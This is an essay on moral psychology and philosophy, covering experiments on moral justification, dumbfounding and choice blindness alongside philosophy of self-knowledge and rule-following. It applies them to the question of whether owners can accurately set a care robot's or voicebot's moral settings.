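Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, first established which principles people's judgements followed and only then asked for explanations. They wrote pairs of stories that differed in a single respect. In several of them, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a man is standing on a footbridge:

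- Evan pulls a lever that drops the man in front of the boxcar, so that his body slows it down.
- Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling in front of the boxcar, but he lets him fall.
- Frank pushes the man off the bridge with his hands.
- Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track, and as a side effect the lever also drops the man in front of it there.

Evan and Jeff differ only in that one acts and the other fails to act. Evan and Frank differ in whether they touch the man. Evan needs the man's body to stop the boxcar, whereas Dennis merely foresees that the man will die. The doctrine of double effect rests on this last distinction.

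On the group's website, 332 people rated such stories on a scale from 1 for forbidden, through 4 for permissible, to 7 for obligatory. The stories formed 18 pairs, six for each principle. In 17 pairs, people judged the two stories significantly differently and in the expected direction. They thought it worse to cause harm than to allow it, worse to intend it than to foresee it, and worse to cause it by touching the victim than without contact.

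The researchers then put pairs of stories side by side, reminded each person which of the two she had judged more permissible, and asked her to justify the difference. They marked generously. An explanation was sufficient if it mentioned any factual difference that could account for the two judgements, even if it was not the one the researchers had in mind. They analysed 526 explanations, and some fell under more than one heading:

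| What the explanation did | Action or omission | Contact or none | Intended or foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a difference that accounts for the judgements | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Gave a principle that does not account for them | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Expressed doubt about how to justify them | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied that the cases differ morally | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Blamed a slip or added facts to the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

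Most people could state the principle about actions and omissions, but fewer than a third of the explanations for the intention cases were adequate. In about one in six of those explanations, people denied any moral difference between two stories they had just rated differently. The gap between the principles remained when the researchers allowed for the size of the difference in each pair's ratings, so it did not arise simply because small differences are harder to explain than large ones.

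People often recognized that physical contact had influenced their judgments, and did not like that it had. One wrote of having been "fooled" because pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, and added that this was now hard to justify. Cushman and colleagues think such people judged by intuition, worked out the principle afterwards, and then rejected it as morally irrelevant.

People who gave a good explanation may also have worked it out afterwards by comparing the two stories. The researchers admit this, and say that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at proving it. For an owner choosing settings from a menu, it hardly matters when she discovers her principle, as long as she can state it. But she would probably do worse than the subjects, because they had two nearly identical stories to compare and a reminder of their own verdicts, and she would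 have only a list of settings.

### Two trains and a heavy man

*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) describes an earlier and larger experiment by the same group that shows how the explanations go wrong. About 5,000 visitors to the website judged a few dilemmas each. In one, Denise can turn a runaway train onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In another, Frank can save the five only by shoving a heavy man in front of the train. Counting only the first dilemma each person judged, 89% thought Denise may turn the train, but only 11% thought Frank may shove the man.

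The researchers examined the explanations of 597 people who allowed the one and forbade the other. They set aside 267 that were blank or added something to the story. Of the remaining 330, only 30% cited any factual difference between the cases as the reason. This was a poor result, given that there were several to choose from: Frank touches his victim, creates a new threat instead of redirecting an old one, and uses the man's death as a means. People who had read moral philosophy did a little better, with 41% citing a difference, against 27% of the others.

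People commonly justified Denise's action by the numbers, since five deaths are worse than one, but condemned Frank's because killing is wrong. Each principle fits one verdict but gives the opposite answer in the other case. An owner who reasoned this way when choosing a machine's settings would switch on both "save as many lives as possible" and "never kill", and would not notice the conflict until the machine faced a case where they gave different answers.

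The researchers used a subtler pair of stories to isolate the distinction between intended and foreseen harm. Ned and Oscar can each throw a switch that diverts a train onto a side track, where a man is standing. In Ned's story the man's body slows the train, while in Oscar's a heavy object behind the man slows it and he merely happens to be in the way. Among people who saw only one of these stories or saw it first, 56% judged it permissible for Ned to throw the switch and 72% judged it permissible for Oscar.

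When the same people judged both stories in one sitting, only 5.8% gave different verdicts, presumably because the stories looked so alike. The researchers therefore wrote to people who had seen only one story, on average 20 weeks earlier, and asked them about the other. Of the 207 who replied, 68 allowed Oscar's action and forbade Ned's. The researchers set aside 45 of their explanations as unclear or embellished. Of the remaining 23, only three were sufficient.

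Three out of 23 is 13%, but Hauser and colleagues calculate that the true share could be between 2% and 34%. Some of the 68 may also have changed their minds in those 20 weeks, in which case they had no principle to state. The 32% figure from the 2006 experiment is more reliable because it is based on far more explanations and on judgements from a single session.

The discarded explanations are a problem for both experiments. Some people said that men who walk along railway tracks are reckless and men who work on them are not. Hauser and his colleagues suspect that people invent such details because they can't account for their judgements. But someone who really had pictured the walkers as reckless had a reason for her verdict, even though the researchers' story didn't include that detail.

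### Moral dumbfounding

The same problem is central to a long dispute over a story used in *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). Some 30 students at the University of Virginia read about Julie and Mark, siblings who decide to have sex one night while travelling together in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret that makes them feel closer. The interviewer asked whether this was all right, and argued against any reason a student gave for thinking it wrong. He answered objections about inbreeding by mentioning the contraception, and objections about emotional damage by pointing out that there had been none.

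At first, 20% of the students said what Julie and Mark did was all right, and by the end 32% did. Many of the others ran out of reasons but kept their judgement, saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". The researchers called this moral dumbfounding. Jonathan Haidt concluded that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards.

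Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had a good reason, namely that they did not believe the story. The researchers asked 24 students to rate how believable they found its parts, from 0 to 100. The idea that the siblings would keep their secret received an average rating of 83, but the idea that their relationship would not suffer received only 25, and the idea that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them received 20.

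Next, Royzman and colleagues repeated the interview with 28 students, who could choose reasons from a printed list and add their own. Of these, 21 disapproved of what the siblings did, and none changed their minds. But after the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, they gave an average of 0.3 reasons, down from 2.0. During the interview, 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. They looked dumbfounded, yet all 21 still refused to believe that the act would have no bad consequences.

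Many had also dropped reasons that the interviewer's argument did not address, for example that the siblings *could* have come to harm. A risk of harm can make an act wrong even if no harm follows, as with drunk driving. When the researchers pointed this out to 17 of them, all agreed that they should not have dropped these reasons. The interview had changed what they were willing to say much more than what they believed. Most explained that they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

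A last study surveyed 53 students over a semester and used a stricter test. To count as dumbfounded, a student had to believe that the siblings' act was harmless, hold that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone, and still disapprove of the act. Fourteen students met the first two conditions, and four of them disapproved. In interviews, two of the four changed one of their answers, and another said he had only meant to report what society thinks. That left one man, about 2% of the sample, who neither changed his view nor resolved the contradiction.

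Cillian McHugh and his colleagues at Limerick have found more dumbfounding than this. In the interviews in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), which used four stories, they counted 17% of responses as admissions of having no reason and another 9% as bare declarations that the act was just wrong. They also built a computer task to remove the pressure to please an interviewer. *Just wrong?*, a later study with non-Western samples, describes the task as ending with a choice of three answers: there is nothing wrong with the act, it is wrong but the person can't think of a reason, or it is wrong and the person can give a reason. In the 2017 versions that included an answer like the second, 20% of students and 16% of an online sample chose it.

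In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues reply to Royzman's team that endorsing a reason when somebody offers it does not show that one's judgement rests on it. They argue that someone should count as having a reason only if she also mentions it unprompted and applies it consistently in other situations. When they tested for this, few people met all three conditions with reasons about harm, and the dumbfounding reappeared. They also point out that Royzman's team had found four dumbfounded students before the interviews, which is significantly more than none. The number fell to one only after interviewers had confronted the students with their inconsistencies, which is also a form of social pressure.

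Both criticisms seem right. A hostile interviewer makes people give up reasons they have, and a checklist gives them reasons they may never have used. So neither 2% nor 20% is a reliable estimate of how many people have no reason for their verdict on Julie and Mark. Others still rely on the effect despite the dispute. Henderson (2024), in *Impact of Religiosity on Moral Dumbfounding*, describes it as the clearest example of people following an intuition and justifying it afterwards.

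Dumbfounding is less of a threat to the morality menu than it may appear, because a slider would require only a rule, not a justification. Cushman and his colleagues noted that the students' verdicts required no principle more complicated than "it is wrong for a brother and a sister to have intercourse". Anyone can state that rule, including a dumbfounded person who can't justify it.

The justification matters when a new case comes up, as it did for the owner who had to decide about the wasp. McHugh's demand for consistency then has practical consequences, because a machine would apply the reason to every case. If someone condemns Julie and Mark because they could have come to harm, a machine using that reason as a rule might also classify it as wrong for siblings to go rock climbing together.

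### Defending the opposite view

Nisbett and Wilson's article became famous, but almost thirty years later Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no experimental research programme was following it up. They had begun one themselves. In their first experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice while holding the picture. In three of fifteen rounds, a card trick left them holding the face they had rejected. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that people failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and that some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

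In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the trick on moral convictions, which ought to be harder to swap than strangers' faces. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a survey on a clipboard, with twelve statements to rate from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). About half the participants rated general principles, such as that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The others rated statements about issues in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

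Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When a participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed the same statements with their meanings reversed. Her ratings stayed in place, so a woman who had agreed that the government ought to forbid email surveillance now appeared to have agreed that it ought to permit it. The experimenter then asked her to read aloud and explain three of her answers, two of which were reversed, and he summed up each one to make sure she understood what her rating implied.

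People corrected about 41% of the reversals on the spot, usually saying that they must have misread the question. A few more said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. More than half the reversals went undetected, and 69% of the participants missed at least one of their two reversals. Three judges read the transcripts without knowing the original answers, and all agreed that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

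Indifference does not easily explain why people missed the reversals, because the ones they missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, a large shift for someone who doesn't care about the question. Some people may have been too embarrassed to object, although Hall and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling them that there was no hurry and that nobody's opinions would be judged, and correcting a wrongly marked form is not very embarrassing anyway. They also gave people several chances in the debriefing to say that they had noticed, which should, if anything, have inflated the number of detections.

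Perhaps people trusted the sheet because the marks on it were their own. If they were deferring to this evidence of what they had said, the result would be less alarming as a finding about moral convictions. It should still worry the designer of a morality menu, whose users will also be looking at their own settings and may defer to them in the same way.

The result also poses a difficulty for Haidt. Hall and colleagues ask why the reversed statements did not feel wrong if moral judgements come from strong gut feelings. They suggest that arguing plays a bigger part in forming moral opinions than intuitionists allow, and that people may persuade themselves while explaining their views. They also see something to admire in this, because it may be sensible not to hold too rigid a position on a subject as complicated as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

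Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, say that others have replicated choice blindness in various domains and that people can come to like the substituted option better soon afterwards.

### Whether confidence is a guide

Participants in the park mostly did not know which of their standards they could vouch for, though knowing this would help. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at catching the reversals than those who didn't.

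How strongly participants felt about a particular statement was a better guide to whether they would notice the reversal. The further a rating was from the middle of the scale, the more likely they were to notice, especially with the topical issues. But even among ratings at the very ends of the scale, 31% of the reversals went unnoticed. Reversing a strong rating also changed it more, since a 9 became a 1 while a 6 only became a 4. Hall and his colleagues think that strong ratings might not be noticed more often if all ratings moved by the same distance.

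When people have to explain a judgement, they sometimes discover that they can't state the principle behind it. In the 2006 experiment, participants expressed doubt in 22% of their explanations of the intention cases, but in only 5% of those about actions and omissions. Other participants confidently gave a principle that did not fit their own verdicts, or decided that they had pressed the wrong button. An owner who only moves sliders doesn't get even this limited warning, because they never have to explain a judgement.

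### At the settings screen

Suppose a care robot can give patients their medicine, and a woman is filling in the menu for her elderly father. She thinks it is fine for the robot to give him a painkiller that makes him drowsy as a side effect. But she would be appalled if it gave him the same pill in order to make him drowsy, so that he would stop bothering the staff.

If she is like the people in the 2006 experiment, she may well be unable to say how the two cases differ, even with both in front of her. Those people were judging matters of life and death, so the figures may not apply to decisions about pills. The screen shows only "may give medicine that causes drowsiness". She leaves this setting on, which gives the robot permission in both cases.

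The designer could list the principle as an option so that the person doesn't have to put it into words herself. Hauser and his colleagues concede that their subjects might have recognised the right principle in a list. They would not have taken this as proof that the subjects had used it, because people can pick a principle merely because it suits a judgement they have already made. The designer can accept a principle picked that way, provided that it fits the person's verdicts.

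The experiments give two reasons to doubt that it will. People readily accept principles that somebody else has worded, including ones they don't apply elsewhere and, in the park, ones they had rejected minutes before. They also reject some principles that their own verdicts follow. The daughter may think it worse for a robot to hold her father by the arm than to lock the door in front of him, but answer no when asked on the screen whether physical contact makes a difference. A robot that followed her answer would treat the two alike. She might be glad of that if she regards her reaction to touching as a mistake, but the robot's conduct would no longer match her own judgments.

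Designers often guard against mistakes by showing users a summary of their settings and asking them to confirm it. Hall and his colleagues did something very similar with their clipboard. If a mislabelled slider or a faulty update had reversed one of the daughter's answers, she would probably have about an even chance of noticing. If she didn't notice, she might explain to the nurse why she had chosen the reversed answer.

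A better check would use cases instead of settings. After she has left the medicine slider on, the designer could describe the two uses of the pill to her on the screen, on different days so that she does not just make her answers match, and ask each time whether the robot may go ahead. She might never be able to explain why she allows one use and forbids the other, but the designer would see from her answers that a single slider does not cover both uses.

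## Whether filling in the menu is a report or a decision

A designer who checks a slider against the owner's verdicts on cases assumes that the owner already has a standard for the slider to match. If she does, she reports it by moving the slider, and her report can be true or false. But she may be deciding on a standard as she looks at the screen. In that case, a setting that conflicts with what she said last week could be a change of mind rather than an error.

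### Conduct, judgement and endorsement

Bendel's wording allows both readings. In an abstract written before a 2020 conference, he promised that the machine would act as its owner would. The abstract published with the proceedings later that year omits that sentence and says that owners replicate "their own moral preferences". Both abstracts are among the posts collected with *The CARE-MOMO Project*.

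These phrases cover at least three things that a machine could copy: its owner's conduct, her current judgement of what is right, and what she would endorse if she thought the matter through.

Suppose a voicebot phones people to make and cancel appointments for its owner, and its menu has a slider labelled "may tell white lies". When the owner cancels dinner with a friend because she would rather stay at home, she often says she has a headache, though she thinks she shouldn't. The slider should be on if the voicebot is to copy her conduct, and off if it is to follow her judgement. Even the "on" setting would copy her only crudely, since if she invents a headache three times in ten, the voicebot would have to do so equally often. It is hard to guess what she would endorse after reflection. She might decide that a small excuse is a kindness to a sensitive friend, or that she ought to give up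 other white lies too, such as praising soup she dislikes.

Copying her conduct seems the least attractive of these options. She lies because the truth is embarrassing to say. Software doesn't get embarrassed, so the voicebot would repeat her lapse without its cause. But other people can observe her conduct, whereas her disapproval of lying might be only something she says. Whether she can settle that by introspection depends on what kind of knowledge people have of their own values, and philosophers disagree widely on this question.

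### Finding out what one values

According to Quassim Cassam of the University of Warwick, the owner has something to find out. He calls knowledge of one's own character, values, emotions and abilities "substantial self-knowledge", as opposed to trivial cases such as knowing that one believes one is wearing socks. In *Knowing Yourself*, a chapter of his book on the subject, he argues that people infer substantial self-knowledge from evidence.

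Much of this evidence is psychological. Cassam imagines a man called Woody who feels dismay and irritation when he pictures his teenagers' bedrooms or remembers leaving his desk untidy. From these "internal promptings" Woody infers that he cares about tidiness, and from that, if he has the concept, that he is fastidious. Behaviour is also evidence, but it can mislead. Friedrich Engels lived very well, yet it would be hard to deny that he was a socialist. A man may treat people of every race impeccably and still feel solidarity only with his own.

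The owner's evidence might be the sinking feeling she gets when she falsely says she has a headache, or her annoyance when she learns that a friend invented one. She infers that she thinks white lies are wrong. She may be right, but the sinking feeling could also be fear of getting caught. Cassam raises the same difficulty about Marcel in Proust's novel, who concludes from his anguish at Albertine's departure that he still loves her. People can also feel such anguish when they lose someone they depend on but do not love.

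On this account, the settings are mistaken if they don't match the values the owner already has. If she minds only being found out, turning the slider off misrepresents her, even if she does it sincerely. She could look for more evidence, for example by asking herself whether she would mind a lie that nobody could detect. Her sister might see the truth before she does. Inferring her values requires a background theory of what it is to be honest, generous or in love, and the experiments on self-report give some reason to worry about the theories people use.

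### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran thinks people do not normally learn their own beliefs from evidence about themselves. He takes an example from Gareth Evans. If someone asks a man whether he thinks there will be a third world war, the man considers armies and governments, just as he would if asked whether there will be one. Moran distinguishes theoretical questions about oneself, which a person answers by discovering a fact, from deliberative questions, which a person answers by coming to a view.

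If the owner treats the slider as a deliberative question, she thinks about what the lie spares her friend and what he would say if he knew, rather than examining her sinking feelings. Her conclusion that white lies are wrong is an avowal, which commits her to their being wrong and does not rest on evidence about her psychology.

Moran accepts that people sometimes have only evidence to tell them what their own attitudes are. A patient in therapy may become convinced that she feels betrayed by someone, even though she concludes that he did not betray her. She knows about her feeling much as her therapist does, and Moran thinks something has gone wrong when a person can know her own attitude only in this way. It would be similarly odd for the owner to say that, judging by her reactions, she seems to be against lying, but that she has no idea whether lying is wrong.

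Moran also explains what is wrong with setting the slider by prediction. Sartre described a gambler who has resolved to stop and then, near the gaming tables, looks to his resolution to hold him back. It can't, because it is only as strong as his present commitment to the reasons for it. In Moran's view, a person who has let someone down can also evade responsibility by treating her future conduct as a purely empirical question, whose odds the other person can work out as well as she can. An owner who turns the slider on because she would probably lie anyway is doing much the same, since she answers a question about what she thinks with an accurate forecast of what she will do.

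On Moran's account, then, the owner can make a mistake by answering the wrong question. She can also be wrong about white lies, perhaps because she forgot that her friend will come round with soup for the headache. That is a moral mistake, which she can make even if she is perfectly clear about her own opinion. Her avowal must still fit the evidence about her. Elizabeth Anscombe observed that a man who says he is going to bed at midnight is not predicting it, but Moran adds that he can't admit he never keeps such resolutions and then simply repeat the statement. If the owner turns lying off but swears at the voicebot each time it fails to invent an excuse, she may be divided about lying, in which case no setting will represent her accurately.

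In The Philosophers' Magazine's *What Do You Really Want?*, Cassam objects that accounts of this kind suit *homo philosophicus*, an imaginary creature whose beliefs and desires always follow its reasons. A man whose doctor has told him to drink less may still want a gin and tonic, and reflecting on what he ought to want won't tell him what he does want. This objection is good for desires but has less force for moral standards, because the owner's standard is what she takes to be right, and thinking about what is right is a sensible way to arrive at it. But deliberation will produce an answer even if she had none before, so the voicebot may act for years on a view she had held for only five minutes when she saved the settings.

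### Putting a value into words

The philosopher Charles Taylor thinks that finding a value and forming it are often part of the same activity. His example is remorse, which can change as a person tries to put it into words. A woman who feels remorse senses that she did wrong but may not be able to say what was wrong about her action. If she tries to work it out and concludes that she did nothing wrong, the remorse may disappear, and if she identifies the wrong more exactly, the feeling may change to fit.

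This matters so much to Taylor because he believes that people compare their desires by strength but also judge some to be worthier than others, which he calls strong evaluation. According to *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, the term first appeared in his 1976 paper "Responsibility for Self". Judgements of worth need a vocabulary. Whether the owner sees her invented headache as tactful or cowardly affects how she feels about it and, in time, what she does.

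A designer who words the sliders supplies some of that vocabulary. "May tell white lies", "may make polite excuses" and "may deceive people for you" could all describe the same software. An owner who was vaguely uneasy about pleading headaches might start calling them polite excuses and stop minding. If Taylor is right, the menu would have helped form the value that Bendel meant it to record.

He holds that a description can be false even if the owner accepts it. She can deceive herself with a flattering word, and a setting is mistaken if it rests on a description that distorts what she cares about. If she accepts the phrase "polite excuses" and still can't look her friend in the eye, the phrase has left out whatever is bothering her.

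Cassam replies that his account can allow for all this, because a thought can both change an emotion and be evidence of what the emotion now is. When a woman decides that her act was not wrong, she stops feeling remorse, and she can infer from her decision that she has stopped. This answers Taylor on how she knows her feelings at any one moment. But it leaves a difficulty for a designer who wants to record her values, because asking about them may change them. He would do better to let her describe the problem in her own words first and set the slider afterwards.

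### Deciding on a principle

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher who developed his view in the 1950s and 1960s, gave decisions a larger role than any of the others did. He thought that moral judgements prescribe conduct, so a person who sincerely judges that one ought not to lie accepts an instruction not to lie, addressed to everyone in a relevantly similar situation, including herself. When she decides what one ought to do in a new kind of case, she makes what Hare called a decision of principle, because she is deciding for all cases like it.

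This almost literally describes moving a slider, because the owner chooses once, in advance, for every call of a certain kind. To test her choice as Hare would, she should imagine, for example, managing a small restaurant that keeps losing Saturday bookings because other people's voicebots cancel by falsely claiming that their owners are ill. If she can't accept that those voicebots may lie to her, she can't consistently hold that her own may lie to restaurants.

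Hare thought that a person could justify such a decision by describing its effects, the principles it follows and the effects of following those principles, until she had described a whole way of life. If someone still asks why she should live that way, she can only decide whether to. There may be no hidden standard for her to misread. The owner can go wrong by not knowing the facts or by refusing to apply the principle to herself, and she can also be insincere.

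Hare distrusted people who profess one principle and live by another, and he thought the surest way to learn someone's moral principles was to study what they did. If the owner says that white lies are wrong but keeps telling them, Hare would suspect that she does not fully mean it, unless she can't bring herself to tell the truth. Shyness on the phone might excuse her lies, but it hardly excuses the setting, because she can turn the slider off in private. So if she leaves it on, Hare would have good reason to conclude that she accepts white lies.

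Taylor objected to giving choice so much weight. He was arguing against Sartre, who described a young man torn between staying with his mother and joining the Resistance. Taylor argued that if the young man's choice gave these two claims on him their force, he could escape the dilemma by declaring one of them void. He can't, so the claims must have had some force before he chose. The same objection seems to apply to Hare. The owner finds the slider hard to set because she already feels bound both to be honest and to be kind to her friend.

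On familiar matters, the owner probably has a view to report, and Cassam's warnings apply. But until she bought a voicebot, she had never had to consider whether a machine may lie for her. There may be no fact about what she thought, in which case she has to decide. A researcher can test a menu answer that reports her view by comparing it with her earlier verdicts, but if she was deciding, he can only ask whether she knew the facts and stands by her choice.

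### Going back and forth between principles and cases

Philosophers have a standard procedure that combines finding out with deciding. Nelson Goodman described it for rules of logic in the 1950s, and John Rawls, who applied it to justice, named it reflective equilibrium in 1971. A person starts with judgements about cases that she makes calmly and without much at stake, and looks for a principle that would yield them. Where the principle and a judgement conflict, she may revise either. She reaches reflective equilibrium when her principles and judgements agree.

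The owner might start with "never say anything you believe to be false". This rules out the lie about the headache, as she wants, but also telling a host that his soup was lovely, which she thinks is harmless. So she narrows the principle to false statements that someone will act on. The compliment is now allowed, but the lie about the headache is still forbidden, because her friend may rearrange his week or come round to look after her.

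Then she remembers the surprise party she organised for her brother. She told him to come and help move a sofa, and he acted on it. She is sure this was all right, so she adds an exception for lies that the other person will be glad of when he learns the truth. Her brother was delighted. But her friend might also prefer the headache excuse to hearing that she didn't feel like seeing him, and then the exception would cover the lie she set out to forbid. She can drop the exception, tighten it, or admit that the headache excuse was sometimes acceptable.

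Her judgements about cases limit what she can accept, and some of them surprise her, so she is partly finding out what she thinks. But she must also decide what to give up, and the procedure has no rule for that. She might keep the judgement she is surest of, although people are sometimes surest of their prejudices.

She may never finish, because any new case or argument could upset the balance. Philosophers who favour a wide version of the procedure also want her to consider rival moral theories and her beliefs about people and society, which gives her much more to keep consistent. Thinking about a case may also change her reaction to it, as Taylor would expect. Rawls doubted whether anyone ever reaches reflective equilibrium.

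If she had thought of the party first, she might have begun with a principle about what people would be glad of and never have condemned the headache. So there may be no single set of principles she would endorse after reflection, because the result could depend on where she starts and how patient she is. A designer who wants the voicebot to follow her reflective view has to choose which cases to show her and when to stop, though in practice she will stop when she needs to book a table.

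### Problems that belong to one person

Some critics think the owner should not hand over moral problems at all. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that a moral problem belongs to the particular person who faces it.

He imagines Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue treatment, he will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who spent his career arguing for whatever is best for the greatest number, though in practice he often favoured his own family. Adam consults a phone app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists with very high accuracy, follows its recommendation, and sleeps well.

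Sparrow thinks that Adam has behaved foolishly. Nobody would object if a man used an app to calculate compound interest or let a good mechanic diagnose his car, since anyone competent could solve those problems for him. Adam's problem is different because the decision remains his. If he comes to regret it, he will feel remorse for what he did, and he can't console himself that the advice was good.

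Who gives moral advice matters too. The same words may be profound from someone whose life gives them weight but banal when "printed on a tea towel". A machine has no such life, and Sparrow can't make sense of the idea that it could feel remorse, so he concludes that no decision it makes can be a moral decision for it.

The owner of a voicebot can reply that, unlike Adam, she hasn't handed over her judgement. She makes up her own mind about white lies and hands over only the conduct. People have long done this with other people. A manager who tells his receptionist to say that he is out has decided to lie, even though the receptionist speaks the words. Sparrow's own conclusion partly supports this reply. He writes that since machines can't be ethical, their designers or users will face the dilemmas and bear the responsibility. He mentions digital assistants that somebody might ask to deceive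 a partner about their calendar, and on his view the person who asked remains responsible for the deceit.

This reply works as long as the calls resemble those the owner had in mind. Suppose she allows polite excuses, thinking of restaurants and hairdressers. Later the voicebot cancels lunch with a friend, who says he has just had bad news from the hospital and asks whether she could still come. The voicebot makes the excuse that she has a headache. She never considered this case, and whether her permission covers it is itself a moral question. By delegating conduct in advance, she has also delegated some judgement, unless the voicebot stops to consult her.

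Sparrow's argument also gives her a reason to make certain calls herself. An apology depends on someone taking responsibility for it. If the voicebot apologised to the friend in June in exactly the words she would have used, he would probably think less of her for having it apologise on her behalf.

### A standard for her and a standard for the machine

Knowing exactly what she thinks about her own white lies doesn't tell the owner whether to apply the same standard to the voicebot. Many people hold themselves to rules they would not impose on anyone else. A vegetarian may be happy for her assistant to order steak for her guests. A woman who gives away a tenth of her income may not want software to give away more of it. Anyone who promises the owner that the machine will behave as she would is overlooking the difference between her standards for her own conduct and her standards for what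 ought to happen.

There are reasons to be stricter about lying with the machine than with its owner. When an owner falsely tells a friend that she has a headache, she can hear from his voice that he is worried and take it back. Her lies are also rare, partly because she finds them uncomfortable. A voicebot can repeat the same excuse on every call. If a million owners allowed white lies and each of their voicebots told one a week, restaurants and friends would hear 52 million a year, and would reasonably stop believing people who said they had a headache, even when it was true.

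People's conduct may also change when a machine is involved. The Oxford ethicist Dominic Wilkinson describes an experiment in which people tossed a coin and could earn more by reporting more heads. Cheating was three times as common when they reported to a machine as when they reported to a person. The result may not apply to the owner of a voicebot, who would be lying through a machine rather than to one. But if it does, a voicebot that copied her behaviour with machines would be less honest than one that copied her behaviour with people.

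The experiments in *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?* (2014) compared human and machine persuaders who used arguments, appeals to emotion or lies. The designer could likewise include two versions of the cancelled dinner in the menu, one with the owner on the phone and one with the voicebot. If her answers differ, the slider should match her answer about the voicebot.

She may find it easier to require honesty of the voicebot than of herself. If she rings her friend and refuses to say why she is cancelling, he will be hurt or alarmed. A voicebot can tell him that she has to cancel and that it has no further information, which is true if she gave it none, and he probably won't be bothered.

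## What the words of a rule leave open

Even if an owner knows what she thinks is right and writes it down in a sentence she is happy with, the machine still has to apply that sentence. The philosopher Michael Klenk gives the example of a vegetarian who must choose between meat-free meals and meat-free restaurants. If she has told a booking assistant that she wants nothing to do with meat, it could book a steakhouse that serves mushroom risotto or rule out every restaurant that serves meat.

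Both bookings fit her sentence, and the one she would want depends on her reason for being a vegetarian. The verdict on the wasp depended in the same way on the owner's reason for sparing ladybirds. The risotto is fine if she objects to eating animals herself, but not if she objects to giving money to businesses that sell meat. She could add "meat-free restaurants only", but then the assistant would have to decide whether that allows a café that serves tuna sandwiches or a vegan restaurant owned by a burger chain.

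### No vehicles in the park

H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford philosopher of law, used a simpler rule to explain why this keeps happening. In a lecture published in 1958, he imagined a law that bans taking a vehicle into a public park. It clearly applies to cars, but it is less clear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that a general word has a core of cases where people agree that it applies, surrounded by cases where they can reasonably disagree. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he used Friedrich Waismann's term "open texture" for the room that the words of any rule leave for doubt about cases its author did not foresee.

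Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers can't remove the doubt in advance. They don't know every combination of facts that will arise, and partly for that reason they haven't settled exactly what they want. A council that bans vehicles from a park has decided that peace and quiet matter more than driving through it, but it hasn't decided whether they matter more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because nobody raised the question. When the child turns up, somebody has to weigh her pleasure against the quiet, and that decision makes the council's aim a little more definite.

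Both reasons apply to an owner too. Suppose she thinks it wrong to read other people's letters, and she has an assistant that sorts the household's post and email. She gives it the rule "never read other people's mail". The rule clearly covers her son's letters from his girlfriend, but it is less clear whether it covers a postcard lying face up or a bill addressed to her late husband. Looking up "mail" in a dictionary won't help with the bill, because she has never decided how much privacy the dead are owed.

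Hart's critic Lon Fuller doubted that a rule's words settle even the core cases. He asked whether the law would stop some patriots from mounting a working military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but we can't tell whether it is allowed without considering what the law is for. The owner's rule has such cases too. If her father has dementia and a letter to him is stamped "final notice", she would certainly want the assistant to open it, even though it is clearly somebody else's mail.

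Hart could reply that the law does forbid the memorial and that the council should change the law. That is a reasonable view of laws, since citizens need to predict how officials will apply them. But the owner wrote her rule only to convey what she thinks, so the rule fails if it gives a result she rejects.

Hart thought rules should keep some of their open texture. Lawmakers could fix the meaning of "vehicle" once and for all, but they would then be deciding cases they knew nothing about, and he thought it better to leave some of these to the courts. The assistant has no court to turn to, so it can either deal with the dead man's bill itself or leave it on the kitchen table for the owner.

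### Following a rule

Hart found most of the doubt at the edges of a word's meaning. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* seems to extend it to every case. Wittgenstein described a pupil who learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, but then continues with 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. When his teacher protests, the pupil answers that he is going on in the same way.

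Nothing the pupil wrote earlier proves him wrong. On the teacher's rule, the nth number is 2n. The pupil's rule gives the same numbers up to n = 500, and 4n − 1,000 after that. The teacher can explain what she means by "the same way", but the pupil may misunderstand the explanation too.

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, apply this argument to machines. People can interpret any rule in an unlimited number of ways, so a clever machine may find a reading that is correct but its makers dislike. A machine whose goal is to make as many people happy as possible might paralyse their faces into a grin. Defining happiness only gives the machine more words to interpret, because "no rule can contain the criteria for its own application".

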